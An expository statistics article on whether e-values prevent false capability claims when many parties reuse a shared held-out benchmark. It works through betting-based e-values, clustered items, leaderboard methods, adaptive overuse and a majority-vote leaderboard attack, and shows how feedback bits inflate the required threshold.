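# E-values and the reuse of a shared held-out benchmark: do they prevent false capability claims?

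## Shared held-out tests and two measures of evidence

A held-out test is the standard way to measure what a machine learning model can do. Someone collects questions or tasks with known answers, withholds some of them from the people who train the model, and scores the finished model on those. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) summarizes the method as splitting the data, letting developers do whatever they like with the training part, and ranking the models on the test part. The test part is the held-out split, each question or task in it is an item, and n is the number of items.

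Several parties depend on the same hidden items in a shared benchmark. The benchmark operator holds the held-out split, scores the models and decides which results to publish. Developers build models and want to make claims about them. Independent auditors test models they did not build. All of them want to know how well a model would perform on new items of the same kind, and the score on the n existing items is only an estimate of that. A capability claim is a statement that a model's true success rate on such new items exceeds a stated level or another model's rate.

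### Why a held-out split works, and when it stops working

The estimate deserves trust because the model is independent of the held-out items, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The developer finished the model without learning anything about the items, so for that model they are a random sample, and its score behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent observations, the chance that the score misses the true rate by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). With 1,000 items, the score will lie within about 4.3 percentage points of the true rate at least 95% of the time.

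That calculation holds for a model that existed before anyone used the test items. Now suppose the operator sends scores back. A developer sees that one version scored 61% and another 64%, keeps the better one, changes the prompt format, and submits again. By the tenth round, the model has been partly fitted to these particular items. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly once the choice of model depends on test feedback, even if the test set stays hidden and no item has leaked. Such reuse is common. Dwork and colleagues mention developers who use held-out data to tune training settings or decide when to stop training, and the ImageNet image-recognition competition, whose entrants used the same held-out set many times.

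Statisticians encountered the same problem long before language models. In a 1983 simulation, Freedman generated data with no relationship between the predictors and the outcome, picked the predictors that happened to look significant, and fitted a regression to them on the same data. The regression showed significant relationships anyway. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that a standard significance level does not account for the many analyses a researcher could have run or left out.

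### Leaks, multiple testing and adaptive overuse

A misleadingly high score can come from three different faults, and people often lump them together under "overfitting to the benchmark".

Test items leak when the questions or their answers get into the training data. The model may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. No formula applied to the scores can correct for this, so the remedy is better secrecy or new items.

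Testing many models fixed in advance causes a different problem. The best score among a hundred models is partly luck, even when the test items are secret. This is easy to correct for, because one can count the models and multiply the chance of an error by their number. On 1,000 items, the 95% margin grows only from 4.3 points for one model to 6.4 points for a hundred and 8.0 for ten thousand.

Adaptive overuse is repeated use of the same test items in which earlier results influence which models are tested later. Dwork and colleagues stress that the correction for a fixed list of models does not apply to this case. The list cannot be written in advance because each new entry depends on earlier scores. Correcting for the number of models actually submitted is not enough either, because different scores would have led the developer to submit different models.

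The Netflix Prize, a competition to predict film ratings, ran from 2006 to 2009. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, report that Netflix held back about three million ratings and received 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. It computed the running leaderboard from half of the secret ratings and picked the winner with the other half. Both halves were equally hidden, but the teams had spent nearly three years reacting to scores on only the leaderboard half.

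### Two ways to measure evidence

A statistical test of a capability claim starts from the null hypothesis that the claim is false. Before the test, the evaluator chooses an error level α, usually 5%, which is the accepted probability of passing a false claim.

The familiar measure of evidence is the p-value, a statistic that falls at or below any level α with probability at most α when the null hypothesis is true. A p-value of 0.05 or less therefore supports a claim at the 5% level, and smaller values are stronger evidence.

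An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe p-values as constraining probabilities and e-values as constraining an expectation, and most of what follows comes from that difference.

To get from an expectation to an error level one needs only Markov's inequality. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and an e-value E nevertheless reached 20 more than 5% of the time. Those cases alone would add more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to its average, and since E is never negative, nothing could bring the average back down. So E can reach 20 at most 5% of the time. In general,

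P(E ≥ 1/α) ≤ α · (expected value of E) ≤ α.

An e-value supports a claim at level α when it reaches 1/α, which is 20 for 5% and 100 for 1%. This threshold keeps the chance of accepting a false claim at or below α. The chance is exactly α only for an e-value that is always either 0 or 1/α, with an average of 1. For most others it is lower, which makes true claims harder to establish.

An e-value is easier to understand as the return on a bet. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) describes a statistician who bets one dollar against the null hypothesis, on terms that return at most one dollar on average if the null is true. The e-value is the number of dollars the statistician gets back. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, and the statistician suspects that it lands heads 80% of the time. A fair bet multiplies the stake by 1.6 after each head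 and by 0.4 after each tail, since those two numbers average to 1. Seven heads and one tail turn one dollar into about $10.74, which is below the threshold of 20. Two more heads would raise the e-value above 20.

E-values and p-values are on different scales. One divided by an e-value is always a valid p-value, so an e-value of 20 yields a p-value of 0.05. But a p-value of 0.05 does not convert back to an e-value of 20. Under one of the standard conversions that Ramdas and Wang list, even a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 9. They explain the gap by comparing a p-value to the payout of the best bet chosen in hindsight, and an e-value to the payout of a bet fixed before the outcome is known.

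Both definitions concern a single claim, but a heavily used benchmark is used to test many. If an operator tests twenty false claims independently at the 5% level, the chance of accepting at least one is about 64%. The probability of accepting at least one false claim is called the family-wise error rate. The false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted claims that are false, is a looser standard. It suits an operator who can tolerate a few wrong entries in a long table. The family-wise rate is more suitable when a single wrong claim would do serious damage.

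### Where e-values came from

The idea behind e-values is much older than the name. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, is an e-value when the null hypothesis specifies a single distribution, and statisticians have used it for about a century. In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville studied betting strategies whose capital cannot grow on average, and he proved the inequality that continued testing now relies on. Ramdas and Wang date the modern work to 2018–2020, when several groups reached similar results under different names. In March 2019 Shafer argued for reporting scientific evidence as the outcome of a bet. That June, Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen developed tests that stay valid when researchers decide as they go whether to collect more data, and in December Vovk and Wang worked out how to combine e-values and convert them to and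 from p-values. Vovk, Shafer, Grünwald, Ramdas and Wang chose the name "e-value" in a video call in 2020, after considering s-value, b-value and several other letters.

### The case for e-values on a shared benchmark

Three properties make e-values attractive to anyone who runs or uses a shared benchmark.

E-values can be averaged without any assumption about dependence, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values whether or not the quantities are related. If five groups test the same null hypothesis on the same items and report e-values of 100, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the average of 20.8 is itself an e-value and passes at the 5% level. The plain average of p-values, by contrast, is not in general a p-value. Multiplying e-values can give much larger numbers, but it requires independent data or bets that are each fair given everything before them.

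Testing can also continue for as long as anyone likes if it uses an e-process, a running e-value that stays valid whenever one decides to stop collecting data. The bettor's capital in the coin game is an e-process. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the chance that this capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. Chugg and colleagues warn that a sequence of e-values is not enough, because one could stop at whichever happened to be largest. Repeated testing with uncorrected p-values raises the error rate. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulated a drug trial with a target error rate of 2.5% and twenty looks at the data, and uncorrected testing passed a useless drug 13–15% of the time.

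Finally, nobody has to announce the number of analyses beforehand. Ramdas and Wang show why this matters with the same run of eight tosses: two heads, a tail, then five heads. The standard p-value is 0.035 if the experimenter planned to toss eight times, but 0.078 if the plan was to stop after five heads in a row. Someone who receives only the data cannot tell which p-value is right. The bettor's $10.74 is the same under both plans.

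Researchers have begun to apply e-values to AI. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) recommends them for audits in which the auditor chooses test cases and decides when to stop during the audit. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a leaderboard that lists one model above another only when an e-process supports the ordering. It controls the family-wise error rate over all pairs and all updates, whatever the dependence between pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it settled 41 of the 45 comparisons among ten models after two complete runs.

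In its strongest form, the proposal is that developers and auditors should replace p-values with e-values, average whatever reports exist on a claim, keep testing as long as they wish, and accept the claim when the average reaches 20. No one would have to model how the reports depend on each other or keep to a fixed schedule.

The doubt is whether the model was chosen independently of the test items. Gao and colleagues state that their comparisons hold for the fixed benchmark and not for unseen items, so their guarantee covers run-to-run noise in a model's answers but not capability claims. *CELEUS* (2026), an e-process method for evaluating language models, assumes the model is fixed before the evaluator draws the items. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), whose guarantee rests on ordinary concentration bounds, likewise requires developers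 to freeze each candidate before anyone collects a fresh sample, and it rules out unrestricted reuse of an old one. A shared held-out split with public scores breaks this condition. Averaging e-values is valid under any dependence between them if the hypotheses are fixed in advance, but a hypothesis about a model chosen with the help of the test items is not fixed in advance.

The question is therefore whether e-values keep false capability claims below the stated error level when many parties reuse one held-out split and build on each other's scores. The sections below start with the simplest case, a claim about a model fixed in advance, and the e-value its scores yield. They then cover the harder case, in which earlier scores shaped the model, and how often reuse has produced false results in practice. The later sections cover the remedies, which are limiting what the operator reveals and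 combining reports so that selective publication does not invalidate them. They end with the loss of power, where power is the probability that a true capability claim passes the test.

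## Turning a capability claim into an e-value

In the simplest case, the developer finished the model before anyone used the held-out split. Suppose an evaluator wants to test the claim that the model's true success rate exceeds 70%, and has 500 independent items of the kind the claim covers.

First, the evaluator states the null hypothesis precisely enough that any two readers would agree on what would make it true. An example is "this version of the model, with this prompt and one attempt per item, succeeds on at most 70% of new items of this kind".

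Before seeing any scores, the evaluator then picks a success rate above 70% to bet on, say 75%. This rate can come from the model's results on other tests, a pilot on items outside the held-out split, or the smallest improvement anyone would care about. A poor guess leaves the e-value valid but tends to make it smaller when the claim is true.

Then the evaluator scores the items and multiplies. A correct answer is 0.75/0.70 times as probable at a success rate of 75% as at 70%, so each correct answer multiplies the stake by 0.75/0.70, about 1.071. Each wrong answer multiplies it by 0.25/0.30, about 0.833. In betting terms, the evaluator gains a fourteenth of the current capital on a correct answer and loses a sixth on a wrong one. With c correct answers out of 500, the e-value is

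E = (0.75/0.70)^c × (0.25/0.30)^(500 − c).

This is the likelihood ratio of 75% to 70%. For 375 correct answers it is about 21.8, which supports the claim at the 5% level. For 374 it is 17.0, and for 370 only 6.2. If a model gets exactly 70% of the items right, the evaluator is left with four cents of the original dollar. The bet makes a profit only if the model gets 363 or more answers right.

Finally, the evaluator reports the null hypothesis, the bet, the date they chose it, the number of items, the number correct and the e-value, so that anyone can check the arithmetic.

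### Why the bet also covers lower rates

The null hypothesis includes every success rate from 0 to 70%, so the e-value must average at most 1 at each of them. If the true rate is p, a single item multiplies the stake on average by

p × 0.75/0.70 + (1 − p) × 0.25/0.30 ≈ 0.833 + 0.238p.

This equals 1 when p is 70% and falls as p falls, to 0.988 at 65% and 0.976 at 60%. Because the items are independent, the expected e-value is the 500th power of that number, which is 1 at 70% and about 0.0025 at 65%, so the evaluator needs to check only the boundary, 70%. Ramdas and Wang prove the same result for every family of distributions with a monotone likelihood ratio, meaning that a higher observation always shifts the evidence toward a higher parameter.

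The test is conservative at the boundary. A model whose true rate is exactly 70% gets 375 or more items right less than 1% of the time, while the threshold of 20 allows up to 5%.

### Choosing the bet

The e-value depends heavily on the rate the evaluator bets on. These are the e-values for the same null hypothesis under three bets, and their average.

| Correct out of 500 | Bet on 72% | Bet on 75% | Bet on 80% | Average |
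|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 0.7 |
| 370 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 0.04 | 3.5 |
| 375 | 7.0 | 21.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 380 | 11.3 | 76.6 | 8.1 | 32.0 |
| 390 | 29.9 | 946 | 1,765 | 914 |

A bet on 80% loses money against a model that scores 75%, even though 75% is well above the null. An evaluator who has no good guess can split the dollar among several bets and report the average, which is also an e-value. Splitting gives a smaller e-value when one of the bets would have been right (375 correct no longer passes), but it limits the loss when a single guess would have been far off.

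The bet can also change during the test, provided each new bet depends only on the scores of earlier items. The evaluator must then also fix the order of the items. In a simulation with normally distributed data, Ramdas and Wang compared several strategies with betting by someone who knew the true mean. In the long run, capital grew as fast as the informed bettor's under two of the strategies, betting on a running estimate and splitting the stake over a grid of values. It grew more slowly under a fixed wrong guess.

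### Comparing two models

Many capability claims compare two models, and the natural test is to score both on the same items. Suppose model A gets 375 of the 500 items right and model B gets 355. Both are right or both are wrong on 400 items. Those items do not affect the difference between the two success rates, which is the share of items that only A gets right minus the share that only B gets right. Of the remaining 100 items, A alone is right on 60 and B alone on 40.

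The null hypothesis is that A's success rate is no higher than B's, so A has at most an even chance of winning an item on which they differ. A bet that A wins 60% of these items multiplies the stake by 0.60/0.50 = 1.2 for each win and by 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 for each loss. If A wins 60 of 100, the e-value is 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or about 7.5. The usual one-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is the probability that a fair coin lands heads at least 60 times in 100. The p-value therefore supports the claim at the 5% level, but the e-value is below the 20 required at that level. With this bet, A would have needed 63 wins to reach it.

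Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, use the same formula for a contest between two answers that a language model gives when asked the same question many times. They write it as (1 + λ)^wins × (1 − λ)^losses, where λ is the fraction of capital at risk, and a tie leaves the capital unchanged. A bet on 60% corresponds to λ = 0.2. The best λ is the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss, divided by their sum. Because these probabilities aren't known beforehand, Ota and colleagues average over a grid of λ values chosen in advance.

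### Partial credit

Some tasks have scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of unit tests that a program passes. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, handle these by betting on the mean. To test the null hypothesis that the mean score is at most m, the evaluator multiplies the stake for each item by

1 + λ × (score − m),

where λ lies between 0 and 1/m and may depend on earlier scores. If the true mean is m or less, the average multiplier is at most 1, and the shape of the distribution does not matter. With m = 0.70 and λ = 0.238, a score of 1 multiplies the stake by 1.071 and a score of 0 by 0.833, so the bet on 75% is a special case. A score of 0.85 multiplies the stake by 1.036, and a score of 0.40 by 0.929. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also prove that every exactly fair running bet on the mean of such scores has this form, so an evaluator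 loses nothing by using it.

Partial credit often gives stronger evidence than right-or-wrong grading at the same average, because the scores vary less. If 250 items score 0.65 and 250 score 0.85, the mean is 0.75, and the same λ gives an e-value of about 323, compared with 21.8 for right-or-wrong grading.

The difference between two models' scores on an item lies between −1 and 1. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 turns it into a score between 0 and 1, and the null hypothesis becomes that the mean of this score is at most 0.5. Counting wins would test a different hypothesis, because a model can win most items by a narrow margin, lose the rest by a wide one, and have the lower average.

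### Items that come in clusters

When items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, a correct answer to the first question makes correct answers to the others more likely. The bets are then no longer fair, and multiplying them is no longer valid.

Suppose the 500 items are five questions on each of 100 passages. In the extreme case, the model gets either all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong. A model with a true rate of 70% then reaches 375 correct answers about 16% of the time, compared with less than 1% when the items are independent, so the 5% error level no longer holds.

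The evaluator can fix this by averaging the five scores on each passage and treating the average as a single observation with partial credit. In the extreme case, where the five answers on a passage are either all right or all wrong, 375 correct answers become 75 correct passages out of 100, and the e-value with the same λ drops from 21.8 to 1.9. The smaller e-value is the correct one because there were only 100 independent observations. If passages have different numbers of questions, the null hypothesis must specify whether each passage or each question counts equally.

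Averaging over items instead of multiplying would avoid the problem. Ramdas and Wang note that the average of nonnegative scores, divided by m, is an e-value however the scores depend on each other. But if scores are at most 1 and m is 0.70, this e-value is at most 1/0.70, or about 1.43, so it cannot reach 20. Averaging is useful for combining e-values that are already large, but it cannot build up evidence from single items.

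### Which population the claim is about

In the 500-item example, the randomness comes from the draw of the items. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question still has a valid e-value, because a different draw of items would have given a different score. The conclusion is about new items from the same source.

Other claims sound similar but concern a fixed list of items. An evaluator with 10,000 items may score only 500 of them, picked at random. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas treat this case separately. The scores are fixed, only the order in which the evaluator sees them is random, and the conclusion is about the average over the whole list. An evaluator who scores all 10,000 items knows that average exactly, but still has only a sample of the tasks the list is meant to represent.

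A third possibility is to run the same benchmark several times. Scores vary between runs because language models usually pick their words partly at random. The claim is then about the expected score on these particular items over further runs. "Model A is better than model B" on a leaderboard could mean any of these three claims.

### BB-EDGE and repeated runs

BB-EDGE, the leaderboard method of Gao and colleagues, tests the claim about repeated runs. They ran ten openly available models 20 times each on the 1,319 problems of GSM8K. In 9 of the 20 runs, noise made the models' ranking differ from their ranking by 20-run average. All the swaps were among three closely matched models.

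Before the runs begin, the evaluator divides the benchmark into blocks whose results do not influence each other within a run. Each GSM8K problem is its own block. In MT-Bench, a conversation test, each block is a two-turn dialogue, and in ACEBench, a test of tool use, it is a dialogue with two or three graded steps. Scores within a block can depend on each other in any way.

In each complete run, every model answers every item. For each pair of models, in each direction, BB-EDGE averages the rescaled score differences within each block and bets that the benchmark average is above 0.5. It subtracts a penalty for the gap between each block's result and a prediction based on earlier runs, so evidence accumulates fastest on items with stable results. The e-process multiplies these bets over successive runs and averages over 41 stake sizes chosen in advance. Direct e-Holm, a rule for testing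 many claims at once, then determines which orderings enter the leaderboard.

The stake on each block must be proportional to the number of items in it, because the null hypothesis concerns only the average over the whole benchmark. If model A leads by 20 points on one half of the items and trails by 20 on the other, a bettor who staked more on the first half would make money even though neither model is better overall. Gao and colleagues prove that proportional stakes are the only nonnegative stakes that avoid this built-in advantage.

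In their simulations, with ten models, 100 items and a target error rate of 5%, BB-EDGE produced no false ordering in 500 leaderboards under any of four conditions. They also adapted an existing e-value method that treats items as a stream of independent draws from one population. It listed at least one false ordering in 0.6% of simulations when the items met that assumption, 39% when items within a block were dependent, 57% when the models had different strengths on different items, and 90% when both were true.

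If the items are new random draws, multiplying over them is valid, because differences in the models' strengths from item to item are an ordinary part of the sampling. The item-stream method fails here, as the 57% shows, because the list is fixed and the method goes through it item by item. The same scores and formula can therefore give an e-value that is valid for a claim about new items but invalid for a claim about a fixed list.

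BB-EDGE settled 41 pairs on GSM8K in two runs, while the next-fastest method with the same guarantee needed six runs to settle as many. BB-EDGE's speed depends on treating the problems within a run as independent. When Gao and colleagues dropped that assumption and treated each run as a single block, they settled only 24 of the 45 pairs after 100 runs. They note that a table of scores cannot establish independence, since runs with different random seeds may still share a cache or some state at the model provider. Their permutation tests found no significant dependence between blocks.

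After 20 runs, the GSM8K leaderboard placed Granite-4.1-8B, with 91.4%, above Phi-4, with 90.7%. That ranking is well supported for the benchmark's 1,319 problems. For new problems of the same kind, Hoeffding's inequality gives each model's rate a margin of error of 3.7 points. Comparing the models problem by problem could narrow the uncertainty about their difference, but more runs cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 1,319 problems.

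BB-EDGE also does not address adaptive overuse. Suppose a developer keeps adjusting a model until it has a higher expected score than a rival on the 1,319 problems. If both models get fresh runs, BB-EDGE will be right to list the adjusted model first, but that ranking does not show that it is better at school mathematics. Gao and colleagues also require that the decision to add a model to a leaderboard with stored results not depend on those results. A new release from another company would usually qualify, but a model that someone picked because of the current standings would not.

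### Common errors

Choosing the bet after seeing the scores is hard to detect. In both worked examples, the bet equals the observed rate (75% for 375 out of 500 and 60% for 60 out of 100), so no other fixed bet would have given a larger e-value from the same scores. An evaluator could get this match by luck with a bet fixed beforehand, or every time by choosing the bet afterwards. For a model with a true rate of exactly 70%, an e-value can average at most 1, but a statistic that bets on the observed rate whenever it is above 70% averages about 11 over 500 items. Multiplying two such statistics from separate sets of items gives an average above 100. A dated record of the bet, made before scoring, lets readers tell an e-value from such a statistic.

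A vague null hypothesis leaves a similar choice open. The claim "The model succeeds more than 70% of the time" does not specify how many attempts the model gets at each item. If each attempt succeeds with probability one half, independently of the others, the model's success rate is 50% with one attempt and 87.5% with three. The claim is therefore false with one attempt and true with three, and an evaluator who has not fixed the number in advance can choose the one that gives the preferred conclusion after seeing the results.

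Counting repeated runs as new items is probably the easiest mistake to make, because the formula gives a result either way. A model with 370 correct answers has an e-value of 6.2. If a second run gives the same answers and the evaluator multiplies them in, the e-value rises to 38.5 and the claim passes, even though no new items were tested. If the model always gives the same answers, an evaluator who keeps rerunning the test this way will eventually accept any claim that started with 363 or more correct. A model whose true rate is 70% gets at least that many about 11% of the time, more than twice the stated error level.

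Ota and colleagues ask a model one question many times to certify which answer it gives most often, a guarantee they describe as "distinct from answer correctness". For a claim about new items, the evaluator can still use several runs by averaging each item's scores across runs and treating the average as a partial-credit score. This reduces the noise from the model's random choices, and n stays at 500.

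## Why an e-value fails when earlier scores shaped the model

In every test in the previous section, the developer finished the model before anyone used the held-out split. On a busy benchmark, that is true of the first submission and few later ones. An e-value must average at most 1 when the claim is false. If earlier scores shaped the model, the same formula can give values that average far above 1 when the claim is false, so they are not e-values.

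### Dependent e-values and data-chosen hypotheses

Averaging e-values for hypotheses fixed in advance gives a valid e-value however they depend on each other, but that guarantee does not extend to a hypothesis chosen using the same items. Suppose 256 models guess the answers to the same eight yes/no items. For each model, a bettor stakes everything on each answer being right, so a right answer doubles the capital and a wrong one loses it all. A model with all eight right has an e-value of 256, and any other model has an e-value of 0. A guessing model gets all eight right with probability 1/256, so each e-value has an expected value of 1. The mean of all 256 e-values also has an expected value of 1, even if some of the models copy each other. Vovk and Wang prove in *E-values* (2019) that any weighted average of e-values is an e-value.

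Now suppose a developer looks at the results and reports only a model that got all eight right, if there is one. If the models guess independently, such a model exists 63% of the time, and the reported e-value averages 162. *EvoSteer* (2026), a paper on AI systems that reorganize themselves during use, gives the p-value form of this example, in which the developer reports a p-value of 1/256, or 0.004, whenever such a model exists. Because the models guess independently, the developer's choice alone makes the reported numbers invalid.

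*Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the statistical literature, calls the practice "double dipping" and traces warnings about it to the 1940s. In 1992 the statistician Leo Breiman called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". Double dipping is harder to notice on a shared benchmark than in the example, because the choice is spread over many months and several companies. Even if each developer records the bet in advance, states the null hypothesis precisely and scores the model once, these precautions don't help, because the earlier scores have already shaped the model.

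### What the e-value literature assumes

Papers on e-values state this limit, though not always prominently. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) presents e-LOND, a rule for testing an endless stream of claims while controlling the false discovery rate under arbitrary dependence. In Appendix A.2, Xu and Ramdas write that their hypotheses "are not assumed to be adaptively or adversarially chosen". They contrast this with adaptive data analysis, the research on data reuse that Dwork and colleagues began, and describe the two fields as complementary. A benchmark operator who missed the appendix could reasonably conclude that e-LOND was made for shared held-out splits, because the first source of dependence the paper lists is data reuse, and one of its examples is Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions.

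Their proof bounds the false discovery rate by a sum with one term per claim. Each term contains the average of that claim's e-value, counting only the cases in which the claim is false. If every such average is at most 1, the sum stays below the target, however the e-values are related. But the proof assumes this limit of 1. The limit can fail when a developer picked the model using the benchmark items, and the proof then doesn't guarantee that the false discovery rate stays below the target.

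*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) makes a similar point about methods that control the false discovery rate "adaptively". In that literature, "adaptively" usually means that earlier results determine the order of the tests, while the list of hypotheses stays fixed.

A second property of e-values can be misread in the same way. In *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, Grünwald (2022) proves that e-values let one choose the error level after seeing the data. He imagines a vaccine trial meant to decide whether to vaccinate everyone over 60. The result is so strong that officials consider vaccinating everyone over 40, where a mistake would do more harm. If officials propose such riskier actions whenever the p-value is small, the expected loss from false alarms can reach three times the agreed limit, whereas with e-values it stays within the limit. A benchmark operator who sees an e-value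 of 150 may therefore decide to apply the 1% level instead of 5%.

Grünwald, however, requires the e-value's formula to be "chosen before data are observed". The formula turns a set of items into a number, and the model is part of it, because a different model would give a different number for the same items. Changing the model in response to scores therefore changes the formula after seeing the data. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) describes post-hoc validity as permission to use data-dependent error thresholds, which is much narrower than permission to choose the hypothesis using the data. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) presents e-values as a remedy for the problems p-values have with repeated looks at the data and with combining results, but neither problem concerns how the hypothesis was chosen.

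### Why optional continuation does not help

E-values are well regarded for research done in stages, and repeated submissions to a benchmark look like such research. Lecture slides from VVSOR, the Dutch society for statistics and operations research, describe a typical case in which one group tests a medication and gets a promising but inconclusive result, so a second group and then a third test it on new patients. The groups can multiply their e-values, and the product is valid whatever each group's reason for continuing. Statisticians call this optional continuation.

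For a product of successive e-values to be valid, *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) requires each new factor to have an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, given everything already revealed. Results from new patients meet this condition because they do not depend on the outcomes of earlier groups. Results from new benchmark items meet it too, so a developer can study every past score, rebuild the model around them and still get a valid e-value by testing it on 500 fresh items.

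Reused items do not meet the condition. Before anyone sees a score, the held-out split could be any sample from the population. Each published score rules out some of those samples, and the developer picks the next model to do well on the rest. The expected value of the next factor, given the scores, can then exceed 1 even though the model is no better on new items. According to the VVSOR slides, "e-hacking" is harder than p-hacking but possible.

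Even with fresh items, a developer cannot count evidence for an old model as evidence for a new one. If a first version has an e-value of 30 and a revised version has an e-value of 2 on new items, the product of 60 is evidence against the hypothesis that both claims are false. The evidence for the claim about the revised version is still an e-value of only 2.

### A majority vote of random guesses

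*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that produces a high score without any skill at the task. The developer submits many sets of random yes/no answers, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and submits their majority vote. The kept sets match the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n items, the vote beats 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), with probability at least 2/3.

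A slightly stronger version reverses every answer in the low-scoring sets instead of dropping those sets, which turns a score of 48% into 52%. The figures below are an original calculation for this version, with 500 items and 100 random submissions.

A random submission's score differs from 50% by an average of 1.78 percentage points. After the reversals, every submission scores at least 50%, and the average score is 51.78%. On any single item, each of the 100 adjusted submissions is therefore right with probability 0.5178, independently of the others. The number of correct votes on an item averages 51.8, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right with a probability of about 64% if a coin toss settles ties. The majority vote should get about 320 of the 500 items right. Its true success rate on new items is still 50%, because it only combines guesses.

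Suppose the evaluator tests the claim that the rate exceeds 50% and recorded a bet on 60% long before the first submission. Each correct answer multiplies the stake by 1.2 and each wrong one by 0.8, so the e-value is

1.2^320 × 0.8^180 ≈ 78 million.

The vote needs only 283 correct answers to pass the threshold of 20. Its score has a standard deviation of about eight items across attempts, so it passes almost every time. The table gives the expected result for other numbers of submissions.

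| Random submissions | Expected score of the vote | Correct out of 500 | E-value at that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 272 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 57% | 286 | 81 |
| 50 | 60% | 300 | 24,000 |
| 100 | 64% | 320 | 78 million |
| 200 | 69% | 346 | 3 trillion |

The row for 50 also shows roughly what the original attack would get from 100 submissions, since it drops about half of them.

This failure is consistent with the condition for optional continuation. Given the 100 scores, the vote is right on an item with probability 0.64, so each item multiplies the stake by 0.64 × 1.2 + 0.36 × 0.8 = 1.056 on average. For a guessing model fixed in advance, the average is exactly 1. A gain of 5.6% per item compounds to a very large gain over 500 items.

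The attack works even when the questions are kept secret. A developer who has never seen an item can submit a program that answers yes or no based on a hash of the question's text. A hundred programs with different hashes serve as a hundred random submissions.

The usual corrections do not prevent it either. Dividing the e-value by 101, the number of models the developer submitted, still leaves about 780,000. If five auditors each test the final model on the same items, they will all get 78 million, and the average of their results will also be 78 million. Averaging keeps the expected value at or below 1 only if each e-value's expected value was already at or below 1.

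Blum and Hardt tested their version in a simulation with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. Under Kaggle's scoring rule, which reports each score to five decimal places, the vote looked much better than chance on those 4,000, but its error on the other 8,000 stayed close to one half.

### Counting what the feedback could have produced

One can repair the e-value by counting all the models that the developer could have ended up with, including those that other scores would have led to. The feedback transcript is everything the benchmark has revealed about results on its items. If the transcript can take M different forms, and the developer responds to each form with one particular final model, then there are at most M possible final models, and in principle one could list them all before anyone draws the items.

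Each model on this list is fixed in advance, so each has a proper e-value. Call these E₁ to E_M, leaving out any model for which the claim is true, because accepting a true claim is no error. The developer ends up with one model from the list, and since e-values are never negative, its e-value cannot exceed their sum:

E(selected) ≤ E₁ + E₂ + … + E_M.

Each term on the right averages at most 1, so the sum averages at most M. Dividing the selected e-value by M brings its average back to at most 1 and restores the 5% guarantee. This is equivalent to requiring the undivided e-value to reach 20 × M. For the 256 guessing models, the reported e-value averaged 162, which is below the bound of M = 256.

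A transcript of b bits can take at most 2^b forms, so b bits of feedback raise the e-value threshold by a factor of 2^b. Dwork and colleagues prove the corresponding result for error probabilities. If an analysis fails with probability at most β for every fixed input, it fails with probability at most 2^b × β when the input is a b-bit summary of the same data. One yes/no reply raises the threshold from 20 to 40, and ten replies raise it to 20,480. An exact score on 500 items has 501 possible values (about nine bits), so a single exact score raises the threshold to 10,020.

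Blum and Hardt represent the submissions a developer might make as a tree. The root is the first submission, and each possible reply leads to a branch holding the submission the developer would make next. The tree can have far fewer branches than the number of replies suggests. Nakkiran and Błasiok consider a developer who learns only whether each claim passed and stops at the first success. After s submissions there are at most s models to count, because every earlier reply must have been "fail". If the s replies could be any sequence of passes and fails, there would be 2^s possible transcripts.

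The correction does not require knowing how the developer turns feedback into models, and the method may involve chance. Nakkiran and Błasiok handle chance by proving the bound for each fixed outcome of the random choices, then averaging over all outcomes. The correction is invalid if the method uses knowledge of the items from outside the transcript, such as leaked questions. The transcript must also include scores that other developers received, if those scores could have influenced this model. If the feedback also affected the choice of claim or bet, each combination of model, claim and bet counts as a separate entry on the list.

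In the majority-vote example, the developer used one bit from each of 100 submissions, namely whether it scored at least half. The final model is therefore one of up to 2^100 (about 10^30) possible models. Dividing the e-value of 78 million, or about 2^26, by 2^100 gives about 2^−74. This is no evidence for the claim, so the evaluator correctly refuses it.

The correction is much larger than this attack required, since the majority vote turned 100 bits of feedback into an e-value of only 2^26. But no smaller factor would be enough in every case. Suppose an operator tells a developer which of the first ten items a guessing model got right, and the developer corrects the wrong answers and changes nothing else. A bet that stakes everything on each of the first ten items and nothing on the others then always returns 2^10, or 1,024, which is the full factor for ten bits of feedback.

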